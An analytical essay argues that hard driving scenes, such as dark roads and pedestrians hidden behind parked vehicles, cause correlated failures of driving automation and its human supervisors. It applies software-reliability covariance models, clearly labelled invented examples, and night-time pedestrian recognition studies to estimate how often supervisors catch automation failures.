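# Hard driving scenes as a shared cause of automation and human-supervisor failure

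## The claim that a human supervisor catches what the automation misses

Driving automation is the software and sensors that steer and brake a road vehicle for some or all of a trip. Much of it still needs a supervisor, a person in the driver's seat who must watch the road and intervene when the automation fails. A few supervisors are trained operators in test vehicles, but many are ordinary owners whose cars can hold a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead. Companies and regulators count on both groups to deal with edge cases, the rare situations that engineers did not build or train the automation to handle well. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio et al., 2023) describes a "general consensus" that vehicles will need a supervisor in the short to medium term because edge cases will keep occurring.

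The consensus may be right that an automated car needs a human supervisor, but whether that supervisor will catch the edge cases depends on which scenes defeat the software and how well people cope with the same ones. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road is hard for both a camera and a driver to see. If many of the automation's failures happen in scenes like that, the human backup is weakest when it is needed.

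### Who is driving

The usual vocabulary comes from the standards body SAE International, which sorts driving features into six levels. The table condenses the plain-language descriptions of these levels in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public.

| Level | What the feature does | What the person in the driver's seat must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drive | Automatic emergency braking |
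| 1 | Steers, or else brakes and accelerates | Drive, and supervise constantly | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Drive, and supervise constantly | Lane centring with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Take over when the feature requests it | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions | Nothing | Local driverless taxi |
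| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Nothing | A Level 4 vehicle without the limits |

The important distinction for supervision is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, PAVE explains, the person is still the driver "even if your feet are off the pedals". The automation steers and brakes, while the person watches the road and judges whether the car is responding well enough. A Level 3 feature prompts the driver to take over when needed, but a Level 2 feature doesn't have to, so it can fail without warning. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2 even though it steers and brakes on city streets, whereas Waymo, as TechSpot notes, runs Level 4 vehicles in mapped areas with nobody at the wheel.

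Test vehicles don't fit the table well. A manufacturer assigns a level based on what it intends the finished feature to do, and no one measures whether the feature can do it yet. A prototype robotaxi can therefore count as Level 4 even though the person in its driver's seat does much the same work as a Level 2 driver. California's regulator treats a vehicle as an autonomous test vehicle whether or not someone aboard is monitoring it.

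### What the supervisor has to do

The best public description of a test operator's job is in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It examines the ride-hailing company Uber's test programme after one of its vehicles killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber's vehicles carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software used these sensors to detect and track objects, and labelled each one a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where each object would go and adjusted the vehicle's planned path.

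The operator had to do the same things by eye, and also had to judge whether the software was already dealing with the hazard. Uber's procedures told operators to monitor both the road and the automation, to take control in an emergency, to hover with their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to report unusual events through a tablet. Uber expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had mislabelled something. An operator who followed that instruction would use up some of the available time waiting.

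An ordinary driver of a partly automated car has the same basic duty as a test operator, but under different conditions. A test operator works for the developer. The January 2025 text of the California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers* limits the job to the manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees. Operators have procedures and training, and they know that the software is unfinished. Uber's operators drove a fixed 11.2-mile loop at up to 45 mph. Uber's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and lighting in which it intended its automation to operate, excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but not night.

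Owners choose their own roads and can switch the feature off when a stretch looks bad. An operator on a set route has less reason to do so. But owners, unlike operators, are not hired to watch the road. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) cites a survey of 1,212 owners that found a worrying willingness among them to look away from the road or do something else while the automation ran.

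### Two forms of the claim

Developers use the first form of the claim to justify putting immature software on public roads. They argue that an operator will correct the software's mistakes. The regulator's version appears in the *Order to Adopt*, the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in April 2026. It defines a test driver as someone who monitors the road, supervises the automation and is "capable of taking over active physical control of the vehicle at any time". According to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must first test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy, and must cover 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. According to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their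 robotaxis* (2026), Uber, Lucid and the software company Nuro began testing their joint robotaxi with a driver at the wheel in December 2025, obtained a driverless permit the following May, and have since started tests with no driver.

Uber's 2018 design shows how heavily a developer can rely on the operator. When the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined by how hard or how abruptly the vehicle would have to brake, it withheld braking for one second. This gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to act, but the software didn't alert the operator. Uber told investigators it worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake or swerve violently for no reason. The NTSB describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure in an emergency situation". In sudden hazards, then, the operator was the main defence for at least that second, rather than a backup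 to the software's best effort.

The second form of the claim, made about cars that people buy, is that a partly automated car is safe because its driver remains responsible. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the owner's manual, Tesla tells drivers, "You are always responsible for safe vehicle operation." Tesla adds that the system may not always detect pedestrians and cyclists, and that the feature that monitors the driver's attention may fail to warn an inattentive driver.

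The second form of the claim tends to treat a driver's responsibility for a crash as evidence that the driver could have prevented it. Canellas and Haga, who study how people work with automation in aviation and military operations, object to this. They describe manufacturers' standard reply to a fatal crash, which is that the driver knew the automation was imperfect and could have prevented the accident by paying attention. They compare the driver to a member of a two-person team who never sees the instructions, must finish the job without notice if the partner gives up, and takes all the blame if it goes wrong. They say designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the person, even when it is a task that people do poorly. Their opinion article draws on older research, mainly about how poorly people stay vigilant over long periods. It gives good reason to doubt that drivers will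 be watching the road, but much less reason to doubt that a driver who is watching will see the hazard.

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out what a developer running a test programme would have to show. The supervisor must be alert, able to respond in time and able to manage the failure adequately. The automation's "failure profile", roughly the kinds of failure it produces and how often, must also be compatible with effective human supervision. This last condition is easy to neglect. A developer with excellent, well-rested and closely monitored operators could still fall short if its software mostly failed where those operators fail too.

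### Two brakes on one hydraulic line

If a car has two brakes on separate hydraulic lines, and each fails independently once in a thousand stops, both will fail together about once in a million stops. If the brakes share one line, a worn pad still disables only one of them, and the other stops the car. But a leak in the line disables both, however well the second brake worked before.

In supervised driving, the scene can act like a single line that feeds both brakes, because the automation and the supervisor face the same road at the same moment. The comparison exaggerates, since a leak in the line disables both brakes for certain, while a dark road only makes the automation and the supervisor each more likely to miss something. People and software also work so differently that their errors might still be nearly independent. But the claim that the supervisor catches what the automation misses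 requires them to fail mostly on different occasions. Shared difficulty is the tendency of the same scenes to be hard for both, so that their failures coincide more often than they would by chance.

The catch rate is the share of the automation's failures that the supervisor corrects in time. Koopman and Osyk calculate the failures that reach other road users partly by multiplying the rate at which the automation fails by the rate at which the supervisor fails to correct it. Suppose the automation fails once every 1,000 miles. With a catch rate of 99%, one failure gets through every 100,000 miles, while with a catch rate of 80%, one gets through every 5,000 miles. The catch rate can't be inferred from a supervisor's record in ordinary traffic, because it applies only to moments when the automation has already failed.

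### Four kinds of hard scene

A hard scene is a traffic situation in which the automation, the supervisor or both are much more likely than usual to miss or misjudge a hazard. Four kinds come up often, and they may not be equally hard for people and software.

Darkness is the plainest example of a condition that can hinder both the driver and the automation. At night, a driver can see little of a bicycle crossing from the side without spoke reflectors, as in Tempe, until the headlights reach it. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it less, while a system that relies only on cameras has limits closer to the driver's. Glare, fog and airborne dust also reduce visibility, but the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), treats them separately from darkness. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency reasons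 that headlights can overcome darkness, whereas the car cannot clear fog or dust.

Occlusion means that something blocks the view, as when a parked van hides a pedestrian who then steps into the road. Neither a driver nor a laser sensor can see through the van, though a sensor on the roof may see over a low car. Tesla tells drivers to be ready to act "especially around blind corners", so it asks for extra readiness where the driver's own view is blocked.

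An unusual road user is a person or vehicle that looks or behaves atypically, such as someone pushing a bicycle across the road in the middle of a block. Uber's software in 2018 assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could still predict a crossing from their movement if it kept recognising them as pedestrians. The difficulty for drivers is that they don't expect anyone there, though they would easily understand what the person was doing once they saw them.

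Ambiguous objects are visible but hard to identify. A shape ahead, for example, might be a stopped car, debris or a bicycle. Uber's software treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and did not count it as a possible obstacle unless it lay directly in the vehicle's path. If the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions and predicted its path again without them. A person has the advantage that they can brake for a shape without identifying it, but they may also wait to brake until they work out what it is.

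### Three reasons why both can miss

Sometimes the automation and the supervisor both miss a hazard because the scene is hard for both. In these cases, the supervisor is looking at the road and the hazard is in view, but the supervisor still recognizes it too late. Two other causes also lead to the same outcome.

The supervisor may not have been looking. After hours of smooth driving, people come to trust the automation and their attention drifts, which researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB attributed the Tempe operator's long glances at her phone to complacency, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Gerling Konrad and colleagues studied attention in seven people who took turns as mock safety drivers over 25 laps of a route in Sydney, while software compared the direction of each driver's head with the positions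 of nearby cars and pedestrians. A clustering algorithm classified ten of the 25 laps as low attention, and attention fell as drivers grew used to the vehicle. The result is suggestive at best, because the study was small, the system did not track eye movements, and the algorithm itself set the boundary between low and regular attention. Koopman and Osyk expect the problem to get worse as the automation improves, since supervising is harder when failures are rare.

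When a supervisor fails in a hard scene, the cause may be complacency rather than the scene itself. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes how a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, just before midnight and hit a parked patrol car among cones, flares and emergency lights. The darkness and odd road layout might have confused a camera, but the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed this. If he was asleep, he would have missed the patrol car in daylight too.

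The remaining explanation is that neither the software nor the driver had enough time to react. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reviewed nine crashes, one of them fatal, and found that the software did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver to it, until immediately before impact. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA adds that the drivers may not have known that conditions had degraded the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. Glare or dust could also have hidden the hazard from the drivers. Shared difficulty, misplaced trust and late warnings could therefore all have contributed to the nine crashes, but the summary does not show how much each did.

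To show that the scenes that defeat the software are also harder for supervisors, a study has to separate that difficulty from complacency and lack of time. Lack of time is the harder one to separate, because hard scenes also use up time. At 45 mph a car covers 66 feet every second. If a pedestrian emerges from behind a van 60 feet ahead, no supervisor can stop in time, however good their eyesight. If the same pedestrian has been in open view for 300 feet, the supervisor has about four and a half seconds. If an alert supervisor takes three of those seconds to make out a dark figure, the difficulty of the scene caused the delay. The evidence for shared difficulty therefore has to come from supervisors who were watching the road and had the hazard in view long enough to act, and who did worse in the scenes that defeat the software than they did elsewhere.

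## How variation in scene difficulty makes two failures coincide

In the 1980s, reliability engineers studying software for uses such as flight control worked out why two channels, the parts of a system that back each other up, can fail together even when neither affects the other. A second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first, so it doesn't protect against them the way a second pump protects an aircraft when the first wears out. One remedy is to have separate teams write the program from the same specification, then have the computer run every version and take a majority vote. If these versions failed independently, engineers could multiply their failure probabilities to get the chance of them failing together, as they can for two brakes on separate hydraulic lines.

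### Separate teams, same hard problems

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only under a condition that real programs are unlikely to meet. They considered all the programmers who might write a program and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose version would fail on input x. Later authors call θ a difficulty function, which gives the probability that a channel will fail in each situation it faces.

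Because the teams work separately, the chance that two versions both fail on a particular input x is θ(x)². The chance of a double failure over all the inputs the program will meet is the average of θ(x)². Someone who assumed that the versions fail independently across all inputs would instead square the average of θ(x). The true chance is larger by the variance of θ, so versions fail together more often than that assumption predicts unless every input is equally difficult.

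Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one applies to both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, so independence would give two tails in 25% of tosses. The actual figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26%. Neither coin influences the other, but tails on the first is slight evidence that the 0.6 condition applies, which makes tails on the second more likely. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives a physical example, an emergency cooling system that has two pumps and needs only one. If the first pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh for pumps of that type, so the second is more likely than usual to fail too.

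The gap between 25% and 26% is small because the two conditions differ little. It grows when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. In a hypothetical distribution from Eckhardt and Lee, no version fails on about 99% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of versions fail on each of the rest. Five versions voting together then fail about 100 times less often than a single version, whereas the calculation that assumes independence predicts an improvement of more than 100,000 times.

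John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different versions of a real program fail independently. They collected 27 versions of a program for recognising an incoming missile in radar echoes, nine from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California at Irvine, and ran each on a million random test cases. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, calculate from the published data that a pair with one version from each university failed together about 11 times per million tests. That is 30 times more often than if their failures were independent, but 64 times less often than an average single version failed. A backup can therefore prevent most failures even when its own failures are far from independent. Popov and colleagues warn against applying either ratio to another project, since no theory explains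 why it should carry over.

### One function for the automation, another for the supervisor

A driver and a driving program have much less in common than two programs written to one specification. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, giving each method its own difficulty function. The same algebra fits supervised driving, where x is a scene, a(x) is the probability that the automation fails in it, and h(x) is the probability that the supervisor does not deal with the hazard in time.

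Suppose that within any one scene the two failures are independent. The probability that both fail in scene x is then a(x)h(x). To get the probability for driving as a whole, average this product over all scenes, weighting each by how often it occurs. The result is E[a(x)h(x)], where E means the average. The automation's overall failure probability, P(A), is the average of a(x), and the supervisor's, P(H), is the average of h(x). The covariance of two quantities is by definition the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so:

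P(both fail) = E[a(x)h(x)] = P(A)P(H) + Cov(a, h)

P(A)P(H) is the estimate under the assumption of independence, and the covariance is its error. If the two failures are independent within each scene, they have no direct link, but they are still linked through the scene, because a failure by either the automation or the supervisor is evidence about which scene both are in.

Dividing by P(A) gives the share of the automation's failures that the supervisor also misses. The catch rate is what remains:

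Catch rate = 1 − P(H) − Cov(a, h) / P(A)

Automation used on public roads rarely fails, so P(A) is small, and dividing a tiny covariance by it can give a large loss.

The covariance is positive when scenes that are worse than average for the automation also tend to be worse than average for the supervisor. It is zero if either function is flat. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) point out in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* that two channels fail independently if every situation is equally difficult for one of them, however difficulty varies for the other. A supervisor who missed 2% of hazards in every scene would therefore fail independently of any automation. The covariance is negative when the supervisor does best in the scenes where the automation does worst, and the two then fail together less often than if they were independent. Littlewood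 and Miller showed that this is possible in theory for software.

Drivers and computers differ enough to give some reason to hope for a covariance near or below zero, but those differences don't determine its sign. Littlewood shows that the worst case in his model is two channels with identical difficulty functions, which nobody would expect a driver and a computer to have. Their difficulty functions can still covary positively, because a camera and an eye both need light even though they work differently.

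Researchers have already applied this reasoning to people who work with software. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) treats a person reading mammograms and the computer aid as one system with two diverse channels. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalyses a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without the aid. It measures the difficulty of each cancer by the proportion of readers who missed it, which gives a case-by-case estimate of a human difficulty function. The equivalent for driving would be to put many drivers through the same scene and measure the proportion who respond too late.

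### An example with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. An encounter is a scene with a hazard that somebody must deal with. Of all encounters, 1% are hard scenes and the rest are easy. The automation fails in 0.01% of easy scenes and 5% of hard ones. The supervisor misses the hazard in 2% of easy scenes and 40% of hard ones. The table gives the expected counts in a million encounters.

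| Scenes | Encounters | Automation fails | Supervisor misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 990,000 | 99 | 19,800 | 2 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 500 | 4,000 | 200 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 599 | 23,800 | 202 |

The supervisor misses 2.4% of hazards overall. If these misses were independent of the automation's 599 failures, we would expect about 14 double failures. There are actually 202, or about 2.0 in every 10,000 encounters, which is 14 times as many. The supervisor catches 397 of the 599 automation failures, or 66%, compared with 97.6% of hazards overall.

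The catch rate is far below 97.6% because 83% of the automation's failures happen in hard scenes, which make up only 1% of encounters. In the formula, the supervisor's average miss rate lowers the catch rate from 100% to 97.6%, and the covariance term lowers it by another 31.3 percentage points, to 66.3%.

If the supervisor instead misses only 1% of hard scenes and nothing else changes, the automation and supervisor fail together about seven times in a million encounters, fewer than the 12 that independence predicts. The covariance is negative, and the catch rate is 98.8%, slightly better than the supervisor's overall success rate of 98.0%. The change raises that overall rate only from 97.6% to 98.0%, but it reduces double failures by a factor of nearly 30.

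A supervisor's overall record therefore puts almost no limit on the catch rate. Bishop and colleagues had a similar problem when they assessed a protection system for a nuclear reactor. They could estimate how often the software failed overall, but not on which kinds of demand. They assumed the worst case, assigning as many of the software's failures as possible to the demands that the other channel handled least well, then to the next worst, until they had assigned them all. The same procedure works on the invented supervisor, who misses 23,800 hazards in a million encounters. If those misses include all 10,000 hard scenes, the catch rate is 16%. If they include none of the hard scenes, it is 99.6%.

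Knowing how the supervisor does in the worst scenes narrows the range considerably. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, show that if two programs have the same difficulty function, the probability that both fail is at most the probability that one fails multiplied by the function's highest value. The same reasoning works with two different functions, so the catch rate can't fall below the supervisor's success rate in their worst scene, which is 60% in the example. Bishop and Strigini caution that a full difficulty function is normally impossible to estimate for a real software project, because it takes many versions of the same program. Researchers have done it for toy problems, including one with around 3,000 versions. Drivers are easier to recruit in large numbers than programming teams, so experiments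 can at least measure how often people miss particular staged hazards.

A low catch rate alone does not prove shared difficulty. Suppose a supervisor looks away from the road 34% of the time, at moments unrelated to the scene, and otherwise never misses a hazard. The catch rate is again 66%, but the covariance is zero. Keeping their eyes on the road would fix this supervisor's misses but would do little for the supervisor in the table. An investigator can tell the two apart by also measuring the miss rate in easy scenes, which is 34% for the inattentive supervisor and 2% for the one in the table.

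### What counts as one scene

The formula assumes that the two failures are independent within a scene, and how reasonable that is depends on how finely scenes are described. Littlewood notes that a program version either always fails on a given input or never does, whereas a pump may start today and fail tomorrow under the same conditions. A supervisor is more like the pump, while the automation is closer to the program, since the same software given exactly the same sensor data would usually do the same thing. The automation has a failure probability between 0 and 1 mainly because a description such as "pedestrian crossing at night" leaves out details that matter, like the person's clothing or the angle of the headlights.

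The supervisor's performance may depend on those same details. Suppose that the hard scenes in the example are equally split between pedestrians in dark clothes and pedestrians in pale clothes. With dark clothes, the automation fails in 9% of scenes and the supervisor misses the hazard in 70%. With pale clothes, the figures are 1% and 10%. The averages are still 5% and 40%, but the two now fail together in 3.2% of hard scenes instead of 2%, and the catch rate drops from 66% to 46%. Someone who measured the automation and the supervisor separately, in broad categories such as "night", would not see this part of the link. Bishop and colleagues similarly warn that their reactor calculation is too optimistic if failure probabilities vary within a type of demand.

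Independence can also break down because the supervisor reacts to the car. A trusting supervisor who vaguely sees a shape ahead may conclude that the road is clear if the car holds its speed, but may look harder if the car twitches or brakes briefly before carrying on. So h(x) has to describe a person supervising automation that is failing in that scene. Experiments on ordinary drivers are useful but incomplete evidence about supervisors, because a person driving the car themselves may have a different miss rate.

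### Templeton's case for independent errors

In his blog post *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Brad Templeton (2018) expected the errors of the car and the safety driver to be "reasonably independent events". He wanted to estimate how dangerous it is to test self-driving cars on public roads. A developer would measure how often the car needs help, and would use road or simulator tests to measure how often safety drivers miss an incident, which he thought might be one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Combining the two rates would show whether the tested car was as safe as an ordinary car with an ordinary driver.

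The result depends heavily on the assumption that the car's failures and the safety driver's misses are independent. Templeton mentions that Google's project, now Waymo, once reported needing help every 80,000 miles. If safety drivers miss one incident in 100, a failure gets past them every 8 million miles. If they miss one in three of the failures that actually occur, as in the invented example, one gets past them every 240,000 miles. Templeton puts ordinary human driving at about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which lies between the two. Many of the failures would have ended harmlessly, so the comparison overstates the car's danger, but the same test programme can look much safer or much more dangerous than ordinary driving depending on the miss rate used.

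Templeton suggested that the errors might even be somewhat negatively correlated. The car is more likely to have trouble in complex situations, he reasoned, but safety drivers may be more diligent then and so miss less. He offered no measurements for this, and he cautioned that drivers grow complacent as the car improves. He also wondered whether there is a "valley of danger" in which a car is good enough to make even professional drivers complacent but not good enough to drive without them.

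His reasoning about complex situations is plausible for visibly busy scenes. At a crowded junction, or beside a school at the end of the day, the many people who make prediction hard for the software also prompt the supervisor to watch closely. People are good at predicting what a waiting child or a waving traffic officer is about to do. The supervisor may well miss fewer hazards in these scenes than on a quiet street, as in the version of the example with a catch rate of 98.8%.

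An unlit road with no traffic, by contrast, looks easy until the hazard appears. Supervisors adjust their attention to how difficult a scene looks, so they have no cue to take extra care here. When a pedestrian steps out of the darkness, both the camera and the eye have little light to work with. Extra attention would help somewhat, but the supervisor has had no reason to give it. A parked van on an otherwise quiet street also provides no cue, unless the driver has learned to treat parked vans as a warning. Templeton's argument therefore depends on whether the scenes in which the automation fails show signs of difficulty in advance.

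Most fleets will meet both kinds of scene, and the dark ones can account for most of the failures that get through. Suppose that half the hard scenes in the invented example are busy, and the supervisor misses 1% of hazards in them, while the other half are dark and look empty, and the supervisor misses 40%. If the automation fails in 5% of each, the catch rate is 83%, and about 100 of the 104 failures that get through happen in the dark. Better sensors would improve this more than better supervisors would. If the car has a working lidar, and the automation fails no more often in dark scenes than in easy ones, the catch rate rises to about 99%, even though the supervisor sees no better at night.

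Templeton's post favoured putting two people in a test car, since a pair should miss less than one person. But two people watching the same dark road have nearly the same difficulty function, which is Eckhardt and Lee's original case. If two supervisors like the one in the table both watched the road, and either could intervene, the catch rate would rise from 66% to 87%. Squaring the overall miss rate of 2.4%, as if their misses were independent, would suggest more than 99.9%. Templeton describes the second person as spending most of the time monitoring the software, though, and that may be the more valuable job, because a screen can show that the software has not registered a pedestrian and the view through the windscreen cannot.

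Templeton also proposed an audible signal whenever the software decides to ignore a detection as a sensor ghost. This would warn the supervisor of some failures that would otherwise be silent. It would also reduce the supervisor's miss rate specifically in scenes where the automation is in doubt, which lowers the covariance. The signal can't help when the sensors detect nothing, and Templeton acknowledged that, with alerts in general, too many are false and drivers may relax because they expect a beep.

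### Multiplying the right two rates

Koopman and Osyk multiply the automation's failure rate by the supervisor's miss rate. This does not assume that the two failures are independent, because their miss rate covers only failures of the automation. Whatever the covariance, the probability that both fail equals P(A), the probability that the automation fails, multiplied by the probability that the supervisor fails given that the automation has failed. The calculation goes wrong when someone uses the supervisor's miss rate for hazards in general as the second number.

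A developer can easily use the wrong miss rate by accident. If its operators miss 2% of ordinary hazards in a simulator, such as a car pulling out in daylight, that figure estimates h(x) averaged over the scenes the simulator's designers chose. To calculate how often the software and the operator fail together, the developer has to multiply the software's failure rate by h(x) averaged over the scenes in which that software fails, each weighted by how often it fails there. A fair test would replay those scenes to operators who don't know what is coming.

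A miss rate measured on real automation failures can still be wrong for one kind of failure if it averages over several kinds. Suppose operators deal with 100 failures. In 90 of them, the car drifts visibly out of its lane, and the operators correct every one. In the other ten, the software fails to see a pedestrian in the dark, and the operators correct six. Their miss rate is 4% over all 100 failures but 40% on the pedestrian failures. A developer who applies the 4% rate to the ten pedestrian failures would expect 0.4 collisions instead of four. Adding more lane drifts that the operators correct would lower the overall miss rate without making pedestrians any safer.

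The two rates must also come from the same roads. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, borrow the idea of an operational profile from software engineering. For a self-driving car, this is the probability distribution over the scenes it will meet within its operational design domain. Changing the profile changes the catch rate even if the software and the supervisor stay the same. In the invented example, the catch rate is 85% if hard scenes make up 0.1% of encounters, as they might on a daytime route, and 61% if they make up 5%, as they might at night. A developer that measured its operators by day could not apply the same catch rate to a new night shift. Fleet records rarely allow a breakdown by scene difficulty, so field estimates of the catch rate tend to average over very different conditions.

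Koopman and Osyk expect supervising to get harder as failures become rarer, through a change in the supervisor. The catch rate can also fall while the supervisor stays just as alert, because of which failures the developer fixes first. Developers meet easy scenes far more often than hard ones and may well find faults in easy scenes easier to correct. Suppose the developer in the invented example removes all 99 failures in easy scenes and none of the 500 in hard scenes. The automation now fails about a sixth less often, but the catch rate drops from 66% to 60% because every remaining failure is in a hard scene. The supervisor misses almost as many failures as before, 200 instead of 202 in a million encounters.

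## Experiments on how late people recognise hazards in hard scenes

Most experiments that put many drivers through the same hard scene involve no automation. Participants drive on a closed road at night, sit behind a windscreen that turns clear for a fraction of a second, or watch clips of real traffic. They are paying attention, so complacency explains little of what they miss. The results therefore roughly indicate how well a supervisor could do while watching the road, and how much worse they would do in hard scenes.

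A driver can lose time seeing that something is there, recognising what it is, and judging that it will enter the car's path. Perception-response time, which runs from the moment a hazard becomes visible until the driver begins to brake or steer, includes all three delays and the time taken to move a foot or hand. Hard scenes differ in which delay they lengthen. Better headlights may help a driver see a dark shape sooner, but they do little for a driver who sees a pedestrian and assumes he will wait.

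### How much road a driver needs

Sight distance is the distance at which a driver could first see a hazard. Road engineers try to keep it longer than the distance a car needs to stop. TxDOT's *Sight Distance*, from the Texas Department of Transportation, gives the usual formula:

Stopping distance in feet = 1.47Vt + 1.075V²/a

V is the speed in mph, t is the time before braking starts, which engineers set at 2.5 seconds, and a is the deceleration in feet per second squared. At 45 mph a car travels 165 feet before it starts braking and another 194 feet while it brakes. Engineers round the total to 360 feet, which is 5.5 seconds of travel at that speed.

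This allowance is deliberately generous. According to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), 90% of drivers need less than the 2.5 seconds allowed, and normal times run from about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. The agency estimates that the mean driver can stop from 45 mph in about 200 feet, the distance a car covers in three seconds at that speed.

The stopping formula uses the same 2.5 seconds for every scene, but highway designers already allow longer where a driver has more to work out. *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (AASHTO, 2019), the US state highway officials' design manual, sets a separate "decision sight distance" that includes extra time to detect and recognise what is ahead. For a driver who must change speed, path or direction on an urban road, it allows 14.0 to 14.5 seconds, or more than 900 feet at 45 mph. This allowance is for planning ahead, for example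 at a confusing junction, and a driver does not need 14 seconds to brake for a pedestrian.

### Darkness

On a dark road, the distance at which a driver recognises a pedestrian depends heavily on what the pedestrian is wearing. In *Seeing pedestrians at night*, Wood, Lacherez and Tyrrell (2014) tested 20 younger drivers (average age 24) and 12 older drivers (average age 72). The participants drove an ordinary car with low beams round a closed circuit. At the end of a 400-metre straight, a pedestrian in a black tracksuit walked in place on the shoulder, and the drivers tapped a touch pad as soon as they were confident someone was there.

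Drivers recognised a pedestrian in a standard reflective vest at 432 feet on average. On some laps the pedestrian added reflective strips around the elbows, wrists, knees and ankles, so that the headlights picked out the movement of a human body, and the average rose to 817 feet. Age made as large a difference as clothing, with younger drivers averaging 825 feet and older ones 424. All of these averages exceed the 360 feet in the design standard.

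Standard eye tests did not explain the differences well. Once Wood and colleagues allowed for age, visual acuity had almost no relation to recognition distance, and only a test of motion sensitivity still predicted it. In a separate experiment, *Even moderate visual impairments degrade drivers' ability to see pedestrians at night* (Wood, Marszalek and colleagues, 2012) tested 28 young adults under normal vision, blurred vision and simulated cataracts. The impairments made pedestrians harder to recognise even though average acuity stayed at 20/40 or better, the minimum for an Australian driving licence, so a supervisor can pass an eye test and still see pedestrians late.

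Plain dark clothing shortens the distance much more. Visual Expert, the website of collision investigator Marc Green, cites a test in which the average driver saw a dark-clothed pedestrian just to the right of the car at 150 feet. The distance was between 50 and 250 feet for 90% of drivers, and it halved when the pedestrian stood on the left, where low beams throw less light.

*Comparing a Timed Exposure Methodology to the Nighttime Recognition Responses* (Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) cites two road studies with similar or worse results. Balk and colleagues measured an average recognition distance of less than 66 feet for a pedestrian in black. Kledus and colleagues fitted drivers with eye trackers, told them the study was about fatigue, and found that their eyes first settled on dark-clothed pedestrians at about 149 feet. The difference may partly reflect the time between looking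 at a dark figure and recognising it, though the roads and drivers also differed.

The table converts these average distances into travel time at 45 mph.

| Source | Pedestrian | Distance | Time at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | Reflective vest and strips on the joints | 817 ft | 12.4 s |
| Wood and colleagues | Reflective vest only | 432 ft | 6.5 s |
| Visual Expert | Dark clothing, on the right | 150 ft | 2.3 s |
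| Visual Expert | Dark clothing, on the left | about 75 ft | 1.1 s |
| Balk and colleagues, cited by Muttart and colleagues | Black clothing | under 66 ft | under 1.0 s |

Suppose a driver travelling at 45 mph takes 0.75 seconds after recognising a pedestrian to get a foot onto the brake, then brakes hard on a dry road, at 0.7 g. The car stops in about 146 feet. A driver who recognises the pedestrian at 150 feet stops just short, while one who does so at 75 feet hits the pedestrian at about 39 mph. At 50 feet, the car has barely begun to slow when it hits the pedestrian. A supervisor who also waits to see whether the automation will brake has even less distance in which to stop.

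These distances suggest that, at 45 mph, miss rates for dark and pale clothes could plausibly differ as much as the invented rates in the previous section.

Brighter headlights seem to help most when drivers already know what they are looking for. Muttart and colleagues describe a test in which drivers who knew they would meet a moose drove towards a decoy at 6 to 9 mph and stopped when they saw it. The median distance was 246 feet with low beams and 482 feet with high beams. *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving*, a review, describes a study in which Graf and Krebs placed a pedestrian model and several small objects along a road without telling the drivers, who detected them only slightly earlier with high beams than with low ones.

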